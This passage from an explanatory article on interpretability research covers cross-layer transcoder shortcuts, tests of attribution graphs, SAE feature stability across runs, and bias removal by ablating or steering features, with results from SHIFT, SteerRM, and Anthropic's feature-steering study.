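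Per-layer transcoders cannot take this shortcut, because each must reproduce its own layer's output from that layer's input. When the researchers trained them on the same network, the second-layer transcoder read the four intermediate values, as the real neuron does.

An intervention can reveal the error even though the CLT gives the correct output on every possible input. If someone sets *e*, *f*, *g* and *h* to zero between the two layers, the original network's output falls to 0, but the CLT's output stays at 1 because it doesn't depend on those values.

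### Do shortcuts occur in real models?

A lookup table is easy to learn for 16 inputs. A language model receives far too many different texts for that, so a CLT may be forced to represent more of the intermediate steps. The same researchers looked for signs of shortcuts in two real models:

- In GPT-2 small, their CLT often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones. Per-layer transcoders trained in a matching way had similar numbers in every layer.
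- In Gemma-2-2B, they made graphs for several dozen prompts with a public CLT and public per-layer transcoders. With the CLT, nearly all the contribution to the top answer came from the first two layers. With per-layer transcoders, it was spread about evenly over the model.

The researchers also compared the per-layer and CLT graphs for a passage of the MIT software licence that Gemma has memorised. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell". The per-layer graph contained features that are active on lists of present-tense verbs. Suppressing these features made the model predict "selling" instead. In a licence the researchers had invented, suppressing them shifted the predictions towards similar forms, such as "publishing" and "printing". The CLT graph had no counterpart to these features and suggested that the model simply looks up the memorised word. Someone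 relying on the CLT graph would not expect an edit to general grammar features to affect the licence text.

This evidence is suggestive, but nobody knows the true circuit in Gemma, so the per-layer transcoders could instead be adding steps the model doesn't take. The same uncertainty applies to the "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features, which reinforce each other in a per-layer graph but are missing from the CLT graph. The two public dictionaries for Gemma also come from different groups and differ in more than their design.

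The larger CLTs for Qwen3-8B show a weaker version of the pattern. When Zhuo and colleagues fixed the average at ten active features per layer but let the number vary between layers, layer 16 had the most, 14.4. But layer 3, which is easy to reconstruct, had 13.8, and the last layer had only 0.9. Early features seem to perform some of the later layers' computation, though this could include carrying information forward as well as skipping steps.

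Per-layer transcoders can also match an MLP's output without responding to changes as the MLP does. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured how each transcoder's output changes with small changes in its input, and compared these slopes with those of the MLP it replaces. In Gemma 3 4B, the slopes matched mainly for features that closely resemble a single neuron. The other features helped reconstruct the output, but their slopes did not match well. The comparison covers only small changes, so the responses to removing a whole feature could be more alike. Still, a transcoder that reconstructs the output well may not predict how the MLP will respond when someone edits an earlier feature.

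### Testing against a known mechanism

One way to judge a feature circuit is to build it for a behaviour that researchers have already explained by other means. For example, GPT-2 small should continue "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number above 11. Hanna, Liu and Variengien found MLP neurons that promote years after a cutoff and suppress earlier ones, and the cutoff moves with the starting year.

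Goodfire used its CLT to make an attribution graph for the 1711 prompt and picked out the features with the strongest edges to the ten most likely answers. It then measured which numbers each feature promoted for every possible starting year. Some features were clearly relevant, such as the one with the strongest input to "18", which is active in ordinary text just before the later of several dates, even when that date is in Roman numerals.

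But the individual features did not reproduce the neurons' behaviour. That same feature promotes numbers above about 60 almost regardless of the starting year, so it would favour 62 even for a war that began in 1790. Another feature contributes only when the starting year is between 6 and 14, and a third only when it is exactly 11. One fairly influential feature promotes small numbers. Other features had no obvious equivalent among the known neurons. One of these promotes even numbers after odd years and is also active in ordinary text between opposites, such as on "and" in "pros and cons".

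The narrow features look like entries in a lookup table, as in the hand-built network. That may be partly an effect of the method, because Goodfire chose its features from a single prompt and would naturally find some specific to 11. Goodfire expects similar features to exist for other years, and a large enough set of them could together produce the comparison that the neurons make. It also measured each feature's direct effect on the output separately and did not ablate combinations of features. The replication therefore shows that a CLT can find features relevant to a known task, but not that its circuit works the way the neurons do.

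### Testing by intervention

Most behaviours have no known mechanism to compare the graph with, so researchers change features in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph's predictions. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) explains that this test is partly independent because the features come from the transcoder but the response comes from the original model. If the transcoder misrepresented the computation, the predicted effects would tend not to appear.

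Ameisen and colleagues tested their graphs on 20 prompts by ablating every feature in each graph and recording how much the later features changed. The rank correlation between the influence in the graph and the measured effect was 0.72, and few pairs of features had high influence and no effect, or the reverse. This is good evidence that the graphs identify which features affect one another. But the comparison used absolute values, so it did not test whether the graphs correctly distinguish features that excite from features that inhibit. The researchers also held attention patterns fixed, so the test excluded any effect that removing a feature has by changing those patterns.

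A second check compared how the same small change affected the residual stream in the original model and in the local replacement model. One layer later, the two resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and the squared difference between them was about 40% of the size of the effect. The mismatch grew substantially over the following layers, especially in the size of the changes. Larger dictionaries were slightly worse, and per-layer transcoders had similar problems. A graph is therefore a better guide to what happens in the layers just after an intervention than to its effects many layers later, which often determine what the model writes.

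A feature may belong to the mechanism even if removing it alone changes nothing, so a failed ablation test is not conclusive either. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) found that removing CLT features one at a time usually had no effect. On average, only about 185 features in Gemma-2-2B and 255 in Llama-3.2-1B had any effect. The paper attributes this to redundancy, since other features can make up for the loss of one. Testing features in groups would be more informative. A successful test, such as replacing "Texas" with "California", supports the path that the researchers tested, but it doesn't rule out other paths that the graph omits.

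### Splitting and absorption

A graph's nodes can also misrepresent the model's computation because of feature splitting, in which a dictionary divides one concept among many narrower features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them, only "say 'during'" features that were each active on some. These features tended to become narrower as the dictionary grew. A graph for one of these prompts would show a feature that seems to stand for saying "during", but removing it would leave the model's other ways of producing the word intact.

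Absorption causes a general feature to stay inactive on some inputs it describes. Suppose the activation on "New York" contains a "US city" direction, (1, 0), and a "New York" direction, (0, 1), each with strength 1. An SAE can represent this with two features whose strengths add up to 2, or with a single feature along (0.71, 0.71) with a strength of 1.41. The single feature reconstructs the activation equally well and has a lower sparsity penalty, so training favours it. The "US city" feature then activates on Denver but not on New York.

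For a prompt about New York, the graph would lack a "US city" feature, even though the model represents New York as a city. Removing the "US city" feature to make the model ignore that property would change its response to Denver but not to New York. To find such gaps, a researcher can check the feature on a long list of cities or train dictionaries of several sizes and compare them. A feature that is active on every city in the list could still be inactive on a city outside it.

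### Do the same features return in another training run?

SAE training starts from random weights, so researchers can repeat it with a different seed and check which features reappear. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with 131,000 features on an MLP in Llama 3 8B and found that only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. They concluded that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up the activations, but not a complete list of the features the model uses.

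In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained a dictionary of about 16,000 features 96 times on one layer of GPT-2. They counted a feature as recurring in another run if that run had a feature whose direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the original. About 52% of features recurred in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% recurred in at most 5%. These results don't conflict with Paulo and Belrose's, which came from a much larger dictionary and a different model.

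The unstable features were active less often than the stable ones, and their labels more often described surface details such as word fragments. Removing them also harmed the model's predictions much less, even though Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones to allow for the difference in frequency. Taken together, the unstable features from each run covered much the same part of the activation space as those from other runs, but the runs seem to divide that space differently. An edge to one of these features may therefore disappear in another dictionary even though the influence it represents is real.

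Stability also depends on the type of dictionary. These SAEs used TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features on each token. SAEs trained with the older penalty on total feature strength had about the same number of active features, but only 0.3% of their features were unstable and 81% were stable. However, they explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for TopK. More training reduced instability only up to a point, and about 8% of the TopK features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

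These differences can exist even when an SAE reconstructs activations well. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on less data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, 2% of the features closely matched the reference after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million, although reconstruction was already close to the reference with the smaller amounts of data. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used artificial activations made from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. Three types of SAE explained 67–73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the true features. TopK SAEs recovered nearly all of them in one of the two settings tested.

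Transcoders also vary from run to run, and larger ones vary more. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that about 9,800 of 32,000 transcoder features had a close match in another run. With a million features, only 22,000 did, or about 2%. In the smaller transcoder, more than three-quarters of the recurring features closely matched a single neuron in the model's MLP, so they correspond to something in the model itself. Such features account for about half or more of all feature activity in the late layers of several models, so part of a late-layer feature circuit may just represent individual neurons.

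Researchers can test feature recovery more directly in a model whose true units they know. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) uses a model in which each MLP output is the sum of a few known vectors, one per active neuron. The directions learned by a transcoder were on average 53% more similar to these vectors than those learned by an SAE. This supports using transcoders to study computation, but the model is built to be sparse, and the comparison does not test the links between features.

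Checking whether a feature recurs across SAE training runs can reveal errors that labels miss. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, few features recurred, yet automatic labelling could still produce descriptions that scored well. But a feature that recurs in every run can still misrepresent the model, because all the runs share the same objective. If the sparsity penalty favors a shortcut or an absorbed feature, the same error may appear in every run.

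## Can bias be reduced by removing features found in a circuit?

A circuit can miss much of the model's computation and still be useful if it shows which features to remove. Marks and colleagues tested this on a classifier that had learned to tell professors from nurses largely by their gender. In their method, SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming), a person reviews the features that influence the classifier and removes those unrelated to the task.

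### How SHIFT works

If every professor in the training data is a man and every nurse is a woman, a classifier can get every example right by using profession, gender or a mixture of the two. Most methods for removing an unwanted signal need some labelled examples in which the two signals disagree. Such examples can be impossible to get, for instance when the data for each class come from a different source. SHIFT relies on a person's judgement instead:

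1. Compute the circuit behind the classifier's answers on its training data. The output measure is the negative log probability of the correct label.
2. Inspect each feature in the circuit, using the texts on which it is most active and the tokens whose probabilities change most when it is ablated. Decide whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Ablate the irrelevant features.
4. If necessary, retrain the classifier on the same data with those features still ablated.

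The person judges the features one at a time, so SHIFT uses the circuit's nodes but not its edges. It needs only a list of features from all layers, ranked by their estimated effect on the classifier. Any information about gender in the error nodes stays in the model.

### Professors and nurses

Marks and colleagues used Bias in Bios, a dataset of professional biographies labeled by profession and gender. They trained the classifier only on biographies of male professors and female nurses. The classifier averages the residual stream from a late layer of Pythia-70M over the tokens of a biography, then applies a linear function. The language model stays frozen, and step 4 retrains only the linear function.

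The circuit contained 67 features, and the researchers judged 55 of them irrelevant. Many of those 55 respond to gendered pronouns or names. One is active on female-related words in biographies of women and promotes "husband" and "née". The features they kept include one for nursing words such as "RN" and one for passages about science and academia.

They then tested the classifier on a balanced set, with equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

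| Classifier | Profession accuracy (%) | Gender accuracy (%) | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Best neuron ablation | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Keyword method | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| Oracle (trained on balanced data) | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

Gender accuracy is how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, counting "professor" as male and "nurse" as female. In the balanced set, half of the men are professors and half of the women are nurses, so a classifier that always names the right profession has a gender accuracy of 50%, which is the target. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest profession accuracy among the four combinations of gender and profession.

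The first two columns also show who gains and who loses. Let *s* be the average accuracy on the two groups in the training data, male professors and female nurses, and *t* the average accuracy on the other two. Then

$$\text{profession accuracy} = \frac{s + t}{2}, \qquad \text{gender accuracy} = \frac{s + 1 - t}{2}$$

Gender accuracy is 50% exactly when *s* and *t* are equal. Solving for the original classifier gives *s* = 99.3% and *t* = 24.5%, so the classifier was wrong about three-quarters of male nurses and female professors. With SHIFT, *s* is 92.5% and *t* is 84.5%. Removing the features therefore lowered accuracy by about 7 percentage points where gender had helped and raised it by 60 where gender had led to errors.

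Retraining improved all three measures, although it could have undone this gain because gender still predicts every label in the training data. The improvement suggests that profession had become easier for the classifier to use than gender. Information about gender may still be present in the model's activations, since gender accuracy depends only on the classifier's answers.

### Features, neurons and keywords

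Marks and colleagues could not run SHIFT on neurons, because they could interpret almost none of the important ones. For the neuron result in the table, they instead chose 55 neurons to ablate using the balanced set's gender labels. Even with this advantage, neuron ablation left much more bias than SHIFT did. But as in the agreement experiments, these are not neurons inside the MLP, and ablating 55 of them probably removes much less than ablating 55 features.

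Using the labels to choose 55 features from the circuit gave the same profession accuracy, 88.5%, but a worst-group accuracy of only 62.9%, compared with 76.0% when a person chose. Some features with a large effect on gender accuracy probably also carry information about profession, and a person would tend to keep those.

For the keyword method, the researchers chose 20 words related to the two professions, such as "hospital" and "tenure", and trained a classifier on how similar each biography's representation is to each word's. This achieved much of SHIFT's improvement without SAEs or a circuit. However, someone has to list what is relevant in advance, whereas with SHIFT they have to recognise what is irrelevant when they see it.

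### What a two-profession test cannot show

The experiment tests only one pair of professions and one unwanted signal, gender. Nursing and academic life have very different vocabularies, and pronouns and names are easy to recognise as signs of gender. Two similar professions would be harder to separate, and a person might have to judge more features that mix relevant and irrelevant information.

SHIFT is also meant to work when nobody knows in advance what the unwanted signal is. In this experiment, the researchers had built the link between gender and profession into the training data, so they knew what to look for. The experiment therefore did not test whether a person would notice an unexpected signal among dozens of features.

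Finally, the measures cover only a classifier's choice between two labels. They don't show whether the language model would write less biased text with the 55 features ablated, or what other abilities it would lose.

### From a debiasing method to a benchmark

Reading dozens of features takes too long if the goal is to compare hundreds of SAEs. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) therefore automates SHIFT and uses it to score the SAE. One version has a language model judge the features. Another trains a second classifier to predict the unwanted signal, such as gender, and ablates the features with the largest attribution to that classifier. The score is

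$$S = \frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}}$$

where the three accuracies are those of the biased classifier after ablation, the biased classifier before ablation, and a classifier trained on the intended label. A score of 0 means that ablation recovered none of the lost accuracy, and 1 means that it recovered all of it. The original SHIFT result without retraining would score (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86.

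*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) includes this test, under the name spurious correlation removal, as one of eight evaluations for SAEs. It uses a single SAE and stored activations, so the language model doesn't have to run again after each ablation. The test removes the top 5, 10, 20, 50, 100 or 500 features from a ranked list, without finding a circuit. The idea is that a good SAE represents a concept such as gender with a small group of features that represent nothing else, so removing them should remove the bias and leave the profession signal intact.

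The suite has a related test, targeted probe perturbation, that also checks for unwanted damage. It trains one classifier for each of several classes and ablates the features that matter most to one classifier. The score is that classifier's loss of accuracy minus the average loss in the others.

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, advises against using either test to compare SAEs. With 500 features ablated, both scores fell as SAEs trained for longer. With only ten ablated, the bias-removal score still fell for two of four SAEs.

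Chanin also trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations made from known features, so it was possible to measure how well each SAE recovered those features. The rank correlation between recovery and the bias-removal score was 0.65 with ten features ablated, but −0.64 with 500. Even with ten ablated, a perfect dictionary built directly from the known features scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. One likely reason is that a perfect dictionary needs only one feature to represent the unwanted signal, so ablating nine or 499 more can only damage other information.

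Success at removing bias is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own concepts. Removing bias can still be worthwhile for its own sake, but the automated version removes less of it. For a public SAE on Gemma-2-2B, Chanin measured average scores of 0.17 with ten features ablated and 0.35 with 500. SHIFT scored 0.86, but it used a smaller model, an easier choice of data, features from every layer and a human judge, which could each contribute to the gap. Researchers still use the score. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026), for example, includes it and adds the SAE's error back after each ablation.

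### Larger models and a shorter route

Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, repeated the biography test on Pythia-70M and two larger models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They compared SHIFT with their own method, CircuitLasso, which finds features by regression instead of by estimating the effects of ablation. For this test, they averaged each feature's strength over the tokens of a biography, at one layer only, and fitted a linear classifier to the resulting vector **z**:

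$$\hat{\mathbf{a}} = \arg\min_{\mathbf{a}} \; \mathcal{L}(y, \mathbf{a}^{\top}\mathbf{z}) + \lambda \sum_i |a_i|$$

Here *y* is the profession and $\mathcal{L}$ is the prediction loss. The penalty pushes most coefficients towards zero. The researchers ranked features by the size of their coefficients, identified by hand those related to gender, and set them to zero in the classifier's input. The classifier is linear in the features, so each feature's contribution to the answer is its coefficient times its strength, which can be calculated without gradients.

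CircuitLasso can also link features in neighbouring layers into a circuit, but the bias test doesn't use those links. Yin and colleagues say the test should not count as "a multilayer circuit learning experiment". A ranked list of features from one layer was enough to match SHIFT, and finding the features took about an eighth of the computing time on the Gemma models. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

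| Method | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 24.4 | 4.1 | 23.4 |
| SHIFT | 76.0 | 43.7 | 67.9 |
| CircuitLasso | 75.8 | 50.5 | 69.8 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 89.0 | 92.4 | 90.3 |
| CircuitLasso with retraining | 88.7 | 92.9 | 91.5 |
| Keyword method | 67.7 | 86.8 | 91.5 |

Without retraining, both methods did much worse on Gemma-2-2B than on Pythia, even though gender accuracy was close to 50%. For SHIFT, profession accuracy was 72.8% and gender accuracy 51.6%, which gives *s* = 74.4% and *t* = 71.2%. Worst-group accuracy was 43.7%. The worst group must be male nurses or female professors, because if it were either of the other two groups, its partner would need an accuracy above 100%. Accuracy on the other group in the pair must then be about 99%. The classifier's predictions no longer followed gender, but they probably favoured one profession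 heavily. Retraining can correct this by adjusting the linear function, and it raised worst-group accuracy above 90%.

Ablation alone does not reliably reduce bias in larger models. The advantage of circuits over simpler methods also shrinks, since the keyword method, which needs no SAE, matches the best result on Gemma-2-9B. A linear classifier on the SAE features, with the irrelevant ones set to zero, reached 91.0% on that model. The task is probably too easy for a model of that size to show whether circuits help.

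### Do more faithful circuits lead to better features?

Unlike these comparisons, *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2026) varies the quality of the circuit. It uses GPT-2 small and prompts such as "The doctor said that", after which the model gives "he" a much higher probability than "she". Each circuit consists of attention heads and MLP blocks and explains the model's answer to a single prompt. Wu and Barez use SAEs only afterwards, to see which features are active in the circuit's components.

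To measure how well a circuit matches the model, they use

$$\text{NDF} = 1 - \min\left(\left|\frac{L(M) - L(C)}{L(M) - L(M')}\right|, 1\right)$$

where *L* is an output measure, such as the logit of "he" minus the logit of "she". *L*(*M*) is its value for the whole model, *L*(*C*) its value for the circuit, and *L*(*M*′) its value for the whole model on an altered prompt, such as "The woman said that". If these are 3.0, 2.4 and −1.0, the circuit misses by 0.6 out of a difference of 4.0, and its NDF is 0.85. Unlike the faithfulness score described earlier, this one also penalises a circuit that overshoots the model's answer.

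Wu and Barez took the 50 prompts with the strongest bias out of 986 and built ten circuits for each, one from the prompt and nine from paraphrases. They kept the 32 prompts for which the best circuit had an NDF above 0.8. For each of these, they set the gender-related features from the best circuit to zero, then did the same with the worst circuit. Before removal, the model's probabilities for "he" and "she" differed by 0.542 on average. Removing features from the best circuits reduced the difference by 0.063, compared with 0.011 for the worst circuits. The reduction per removed feature was also larger for the best circuits, at 0.006 compared with 0.001, so the number of features removed doesn't fully explain their larger effect.

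This is the most direct evidence that a circuit's quality affects which features it leads to. But removing the features found with even the best circuits left nearly 90% of the original bias, and Wu and Barez had excluded the prompts for which they found no good circuit. They also didn't compare these features with a list ranked without a circuit, so the experiment shows that a good circuit is better than a bad one, but not that a circuit is necessary.

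A second test used one circuit per prompt and kept all 50 prompts. The reduction averaged 0.066 for the 27 circuits with an NDF above 0.8 and 0.038 for the other 23. This comparison is weaker because the two groups contain different prompts, and the high-NDF group started with a somewhat larger logit bias.

### Formatting bias in reward models

The same approach can work for a bias unrelated to gender. A reward model scores responses, and developers use the scores to train language models. Many reward models give higher scores to text with Markdown formatting, such as headings and bold type, even when the content is wrong. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reduced this preference without using a circuit or retraining.

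They generated 500 pairs of responses with the same content, one formatted and one plain, and measured how much stronger each feature was on the formatted version. They ranked features by the average difference, favoring those whose difference varied little between pairs. Then they set the top ten to zero whenever the reward model scored a response. Because their SAEs came from the base language model, they searched only the first ten layers, where the SAEs still reconstructed the reward models' activations well.

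Their benchmark, RM-Bench, asks a reward model to prefer a correct response to an incorrect one. In the Hard part, only the incorrect response has the better formatting. In the Easy part, only the correct one does, and in the Normal part the formatting is the same. These are the average accuracies for six reward models based on Llama-3.1-8B:

| Part of the benchmark | Before (%) | After (%) | Change (points) |
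|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 88.1 | 83.0 | −5.1 |
| Normal | 74.2 | 73.1 | −1.0 |
| Hard | 46.2 | 53.5 | +7.3 |

The loss on the Easy part is mostly expected, since formatting there favours the right answer and now helps less. The Normal part is a better test of damage, and accuracy there barely changed. But the gap between Easy and Hard, which measures how much formatting matters, shrank only from 41.9 to 29.5 points, so most of the bias remained. Sun and colleagues found similar changes in a reward model based on Gemma-2-2B. In one of the Llama-based models, the method also removed a preference for polite wording.

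They conclude that SAE features are necessary, because a simpler method failed badly. That method subtracted the average difference between activations on formatted and plain responses at each layer. Overall accuracy fell to between 48% and 60%. But in two models the subtraction reversed the bias, with accuracy of about 20% on the Easy part and 81% on the Hard part. It may have been too strong in those models, and a weaker subtraction might have worked better.

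Removing features found in one reward model also reduced the bias in the other five, but sometimes substantially lowered accuracy on the Normal part. In one of the five, Tulu, accuracy rose from 33.9% to 62.3% on the Hard part but fell from 73.8% to 63.4% on the Normal part. Removing ten features chosen for Tulu itself had lowered Normal accuracy by only 0.2 points. Sun and colleagues suggest that Tulu uses some of the transferred features to judge clarity or structure. The ranking can't detect such uses because it measures only how strongly a feature responds to formatting.

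## What else changes when a bias-related feature or neuron is suppressed?

Removing features can reduce a bias, as SHIFT did, but finding the side effects takes tests of behaviour that the researchers did not mean to change. A side effect can have at least three causes:

- The model uses the same computation for the bias and for something else. Removing that computation then harms both, however precisely a researcher does it.
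- The feature or neuron mixes two things that the model treats separately. A better dictionary might split them.
- The intervention is too strong and pushes the activations so far from their usual values that the model works badly in general. A gentler intervention would do less harm.

### Steering 29 features in Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) was one of the first systematic tests. It examined 29 features, most of them related to social bias or political views, from a dictionary of millions for Claude 3 Sonnet's residual stream. The researchers added a multiple of each feature's direction to the activations on both the user's question and the answer, and varied this multiple, called the steering factor, from −20 to 20.

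They first looked for the range in which the model kept its general abilities, using exam questions from many subjects (the MMLU benchmark) and questions about biomedical research. For all 29 features, accuracy held up reasonably well between −5 and 5 and fell sharply beyond that. They then measured bias within this range with BBQ, a benchmark covering nine kinds of social bias, whose questions describe a situation and ask about the people in it. In an example from a multilingual version, a grandfather and his grandson are trying to book a cab by phone, and the model has to say who was uncomfortable with the phone. If the text gives no clue, the right answer is that it's impossible to tell.

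One feature, labelled "gender bias awareness", is active on discussions of gender bias. Raising its steering factor from −5 to 5 increased the gender bias score by 10%, although the label might suggest a decrease. It also increased the age bias score by 13%, even though the feature isn't necessarily active on text about age. The *Appendix to “Evaluating Feature Steering”* (Durmus, 2024) gives an example. Asked to complete "I asked the nurse a question, and", the unsteered model offered sentences with both "he" and "she". At a factor of 5, it used "she" and added a remark about nursing being historically female-dominated. At 12, well outside the safe range, it talked about women in elementary teaching instead.

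The age result is a side effect of steering, and ablation might not cause it. Steering adds a feature's direction even where the feature is inactive, so it can change answers to questions unrelated to the feature. Ablating a feature has no effect on the model's answer if the feature is inactive throughout the prompt.

Political features had side effects too. Raising a "pro-life and anti-abortion" feature from −5 to 5 increased the share of anti-abortion answers by 50%, but also increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%. A feature for immigrants taking jobs changed anti-immigration answers by only 3.9%. Prompts also linked the two topics. When Durmus told the model that it generally supported abortion rights, it chose anti-immigration answers 16.3% of the time, compared with 51.5% when told that it generally opposed abortion. A prompt doesn't edit any feature, so the model seems to associate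 these opinions already, perhaps because they often occur together in its training data. The pattern was not completely regular, since a prompt in strong support of abortion rights gave 40.9%.

Raising either the "neutrality" feature or the "multiple perspectives" feature tended to lower bias scores on all nine dimensions. At a factor of 5, the "multiple perspectives" feature reduced age bias by 17% and disability bias by 7% compared with no steering, without lowering accuracy on the benchmark. The "neutrality" feature slightly lowered accuracy.

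Anthropic concluded that the texts that activate a feature do not reliably predict the effects of steering it. The researchers suggested that features do not operate in isolation, and that studying them in circuits might explain the unexpected effects and allow more precise steering. The study predates attribution graphs and did not trace any circuits.

### What steering several features costs

*Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) later found much larger losses of general ability. The study tested Auto Steer, a Goodfire tool that turns a request such as "be funny" into new values for several SAE features. The tool generates examples with and without the behaviour, finds features that distinguish them, and chooses a strength for each feature. The researchers compared Auto Steer with putting the request in the prompt, using 14 requests and 171 MMLU questions. A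 language model rated each answer from 1 to 5 for coherence and for how well it showed the requested behaviour.

| Model and measure | No request | Prompt | Auto Steer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B: accuracy (%) | 64.1 | 66.2 | 46.3 | 52.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B: coherence | 4.6 | 4.6 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B: behaviour | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B: accuracy (%) | 85.5 | 86.9 | 73.4 | 79.0 |
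| Llama 3.3 70B: coherence | 4.9 | 4.9 | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B: behaviour | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.6 | 3.3 |

Steering produced more of the requested behaviour than prompting did, but it also greatly reduced accuracy. The largest drop came from steering the smaller model to be educational and accessible, which lowered its accuracy from 66.1% to 24.7%, about what guessing among four options would give. Part of the drop came from answers too garbled to contain a marked choice, which counted as wrong.

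Prompting for the same behaviour did not cause this damage, so the behaviour itself was not the cause. But Sprejer and colleagues tested only the tool's recommended strength, and a weaker setting might have kept some of the behaviour with less damage. The experiment therefore can't show whether the damage came from the choice of features or from the strength setting. It also did not measure bias.

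Steering can disturb the model's internal state as well as its answers. In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) describes how steering can perturb unrelated features and work inconsistently across contexts, and tries to predict these problems before steering.

### Ablating stereotype features one at a time

Ablation is closer to what SHIFT does. In *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs*, Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues (2026) looked for features that respond differently to a stereotyped answer and its alternative, such as "grandfather" and "grandson" in the question about the phone. They kept the top three features for each combination of layer, kind of activation and social category, such as age or disability. They then set residual-stream features to zero one at a time and measured the change in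 bias on a separate benchmark in English, Spanish and Dutch, where a negative change means less bias.

| Dictionary | Model | Features ablated | Average change in bias | Tests in which bias fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Scope | Llama-3.1-8B | 535 | −0.055 | 62.5% |
| Llama-Multi | Llama-3.1-8B | 499 | +0.0002 | 43.4% |
| Gemma-Scope | Gemma-2-9B | 744 | −0.016 | 58.1% |
| Qwen-Multi | Qwen3-8B | 702 | −0.0008 | 50.6% |

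Many ablations made bias worse, perhaps because a feature that is stronger on a stereotyped answer can still help the model avoid that answer. Of 139 Llama-Scope features with descriptions, 123 matched the social category for which the researchers had selected them, but a match did not establish whether ablating the feature would raise or lower bias. For disability, ablation increased bias by an average of 0.280 with Llama-Scope and decreased it by an average of 0.090 with Gemma-Scope.

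Depending on the dictionary, only 6–18% of features had stable effects across the three languages, so removing a feature could have a different effect in Dutch than it did in English.

No feature had a stable effect across social categories, but this doesn't necessarily mean that removing the features had harmful side effects. Tumurchuluun and colleagues called a feature stable if the spread of its effects divided by their average size was below 0.5. If removing a feature lowers age bias by 0.3 and leaves five other biases unchanged, the ratio is about 2.2, so the feature fails the test even though removing it does what a researcher would want. A feature also fails if removing it lowers one bias and raises another, and the count of stable features doesn't distinguish between these cases.

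The two Llama dictionaries gave very different results for the same model, which suggests that the outcome depends on how a dictionary divides up the activations. But Llama-Scope has about 50 active features per token and Llama-Multi about 10,800, so removing one Llama-Multi feature probably removes much less of the activation. The ablation also leaves out the SAE's reconstruction error, which accounts for some of the measured change if the baseline was the unmodified model.

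### The nurse and the woman

A model that continues "The nurse is nice, isn't" with "she" is relying on a stereotype. If it continues "The woman is nice, isn't" with "she", it is using the meaning of the word. Veloso and Schütze (2026), in *GKnow*, call the first stereotypical gender and the second factual gender. They built a benchmark to test both, with prompts that ask for pronouns, names, or words such as "female". (They count the gender usually associated with a name as factual, while acknowledging that this assumption can be wrong.)

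They first compared circuits whose nodes are attention heads and MLP blocks, in Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-7B. For each type of prompt, they looked for the smallest circuit that recovered at least 80% of the model's performance. The stereotypical and factual circuits overlapped heavily, and each recovered much of the model's performance on the other's prompts. In Llama, the circuit for giving the gender of people such as nurses had a faithfulness of 1.0 on prompts such as "She identifies as". The overlap is weak evidence by itself, since Li and Subramani found that such circuits overlap heavily even between unrelated tasks.

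Veloso and Schütze then tested MLP neurons. They used integrated gradients to find the 50 that contributed most when the model gave the gender of stereotyped people, and set them to zero. Llama-3.1-8B has about 459,000 MLP neurons. The table shows how the model divided its probability (in per cent) among the expected gender, the opposite gender and a neutral word ("they" or "person").

| Answer | Stereotype, before | Stereotype, after | Fact, before | Fact, after |
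|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected gender | 67.7 | 47.0 | 91.5 | 79.9 |
| Opposite gender | 28.9 | 23.8 | 7.2 | 12.4 |
| Neutral | 3.4 | 29.2 | 1.3 | 7.8 |

The stereotyped answer lost 20.6 percentage points, but the factual answer also lost 11.6. The expected answer was the most likely of the three on every factual prompt before the ablation, but on only about nine in ten afterwards.

The ablation mostly made the model less likely to mention gender. On the stereotype prompts, nearly all the lost probability went to the neutral word, and the opposite gender became less likely too. Excluding the neutral word, the expected gender's share of the probability fell only from about 70% to 66% on stereotypes, and from about 93% to 87% on facts. By this measure, the ablation weakened factual gender associations slightly more than stereotypical ones.

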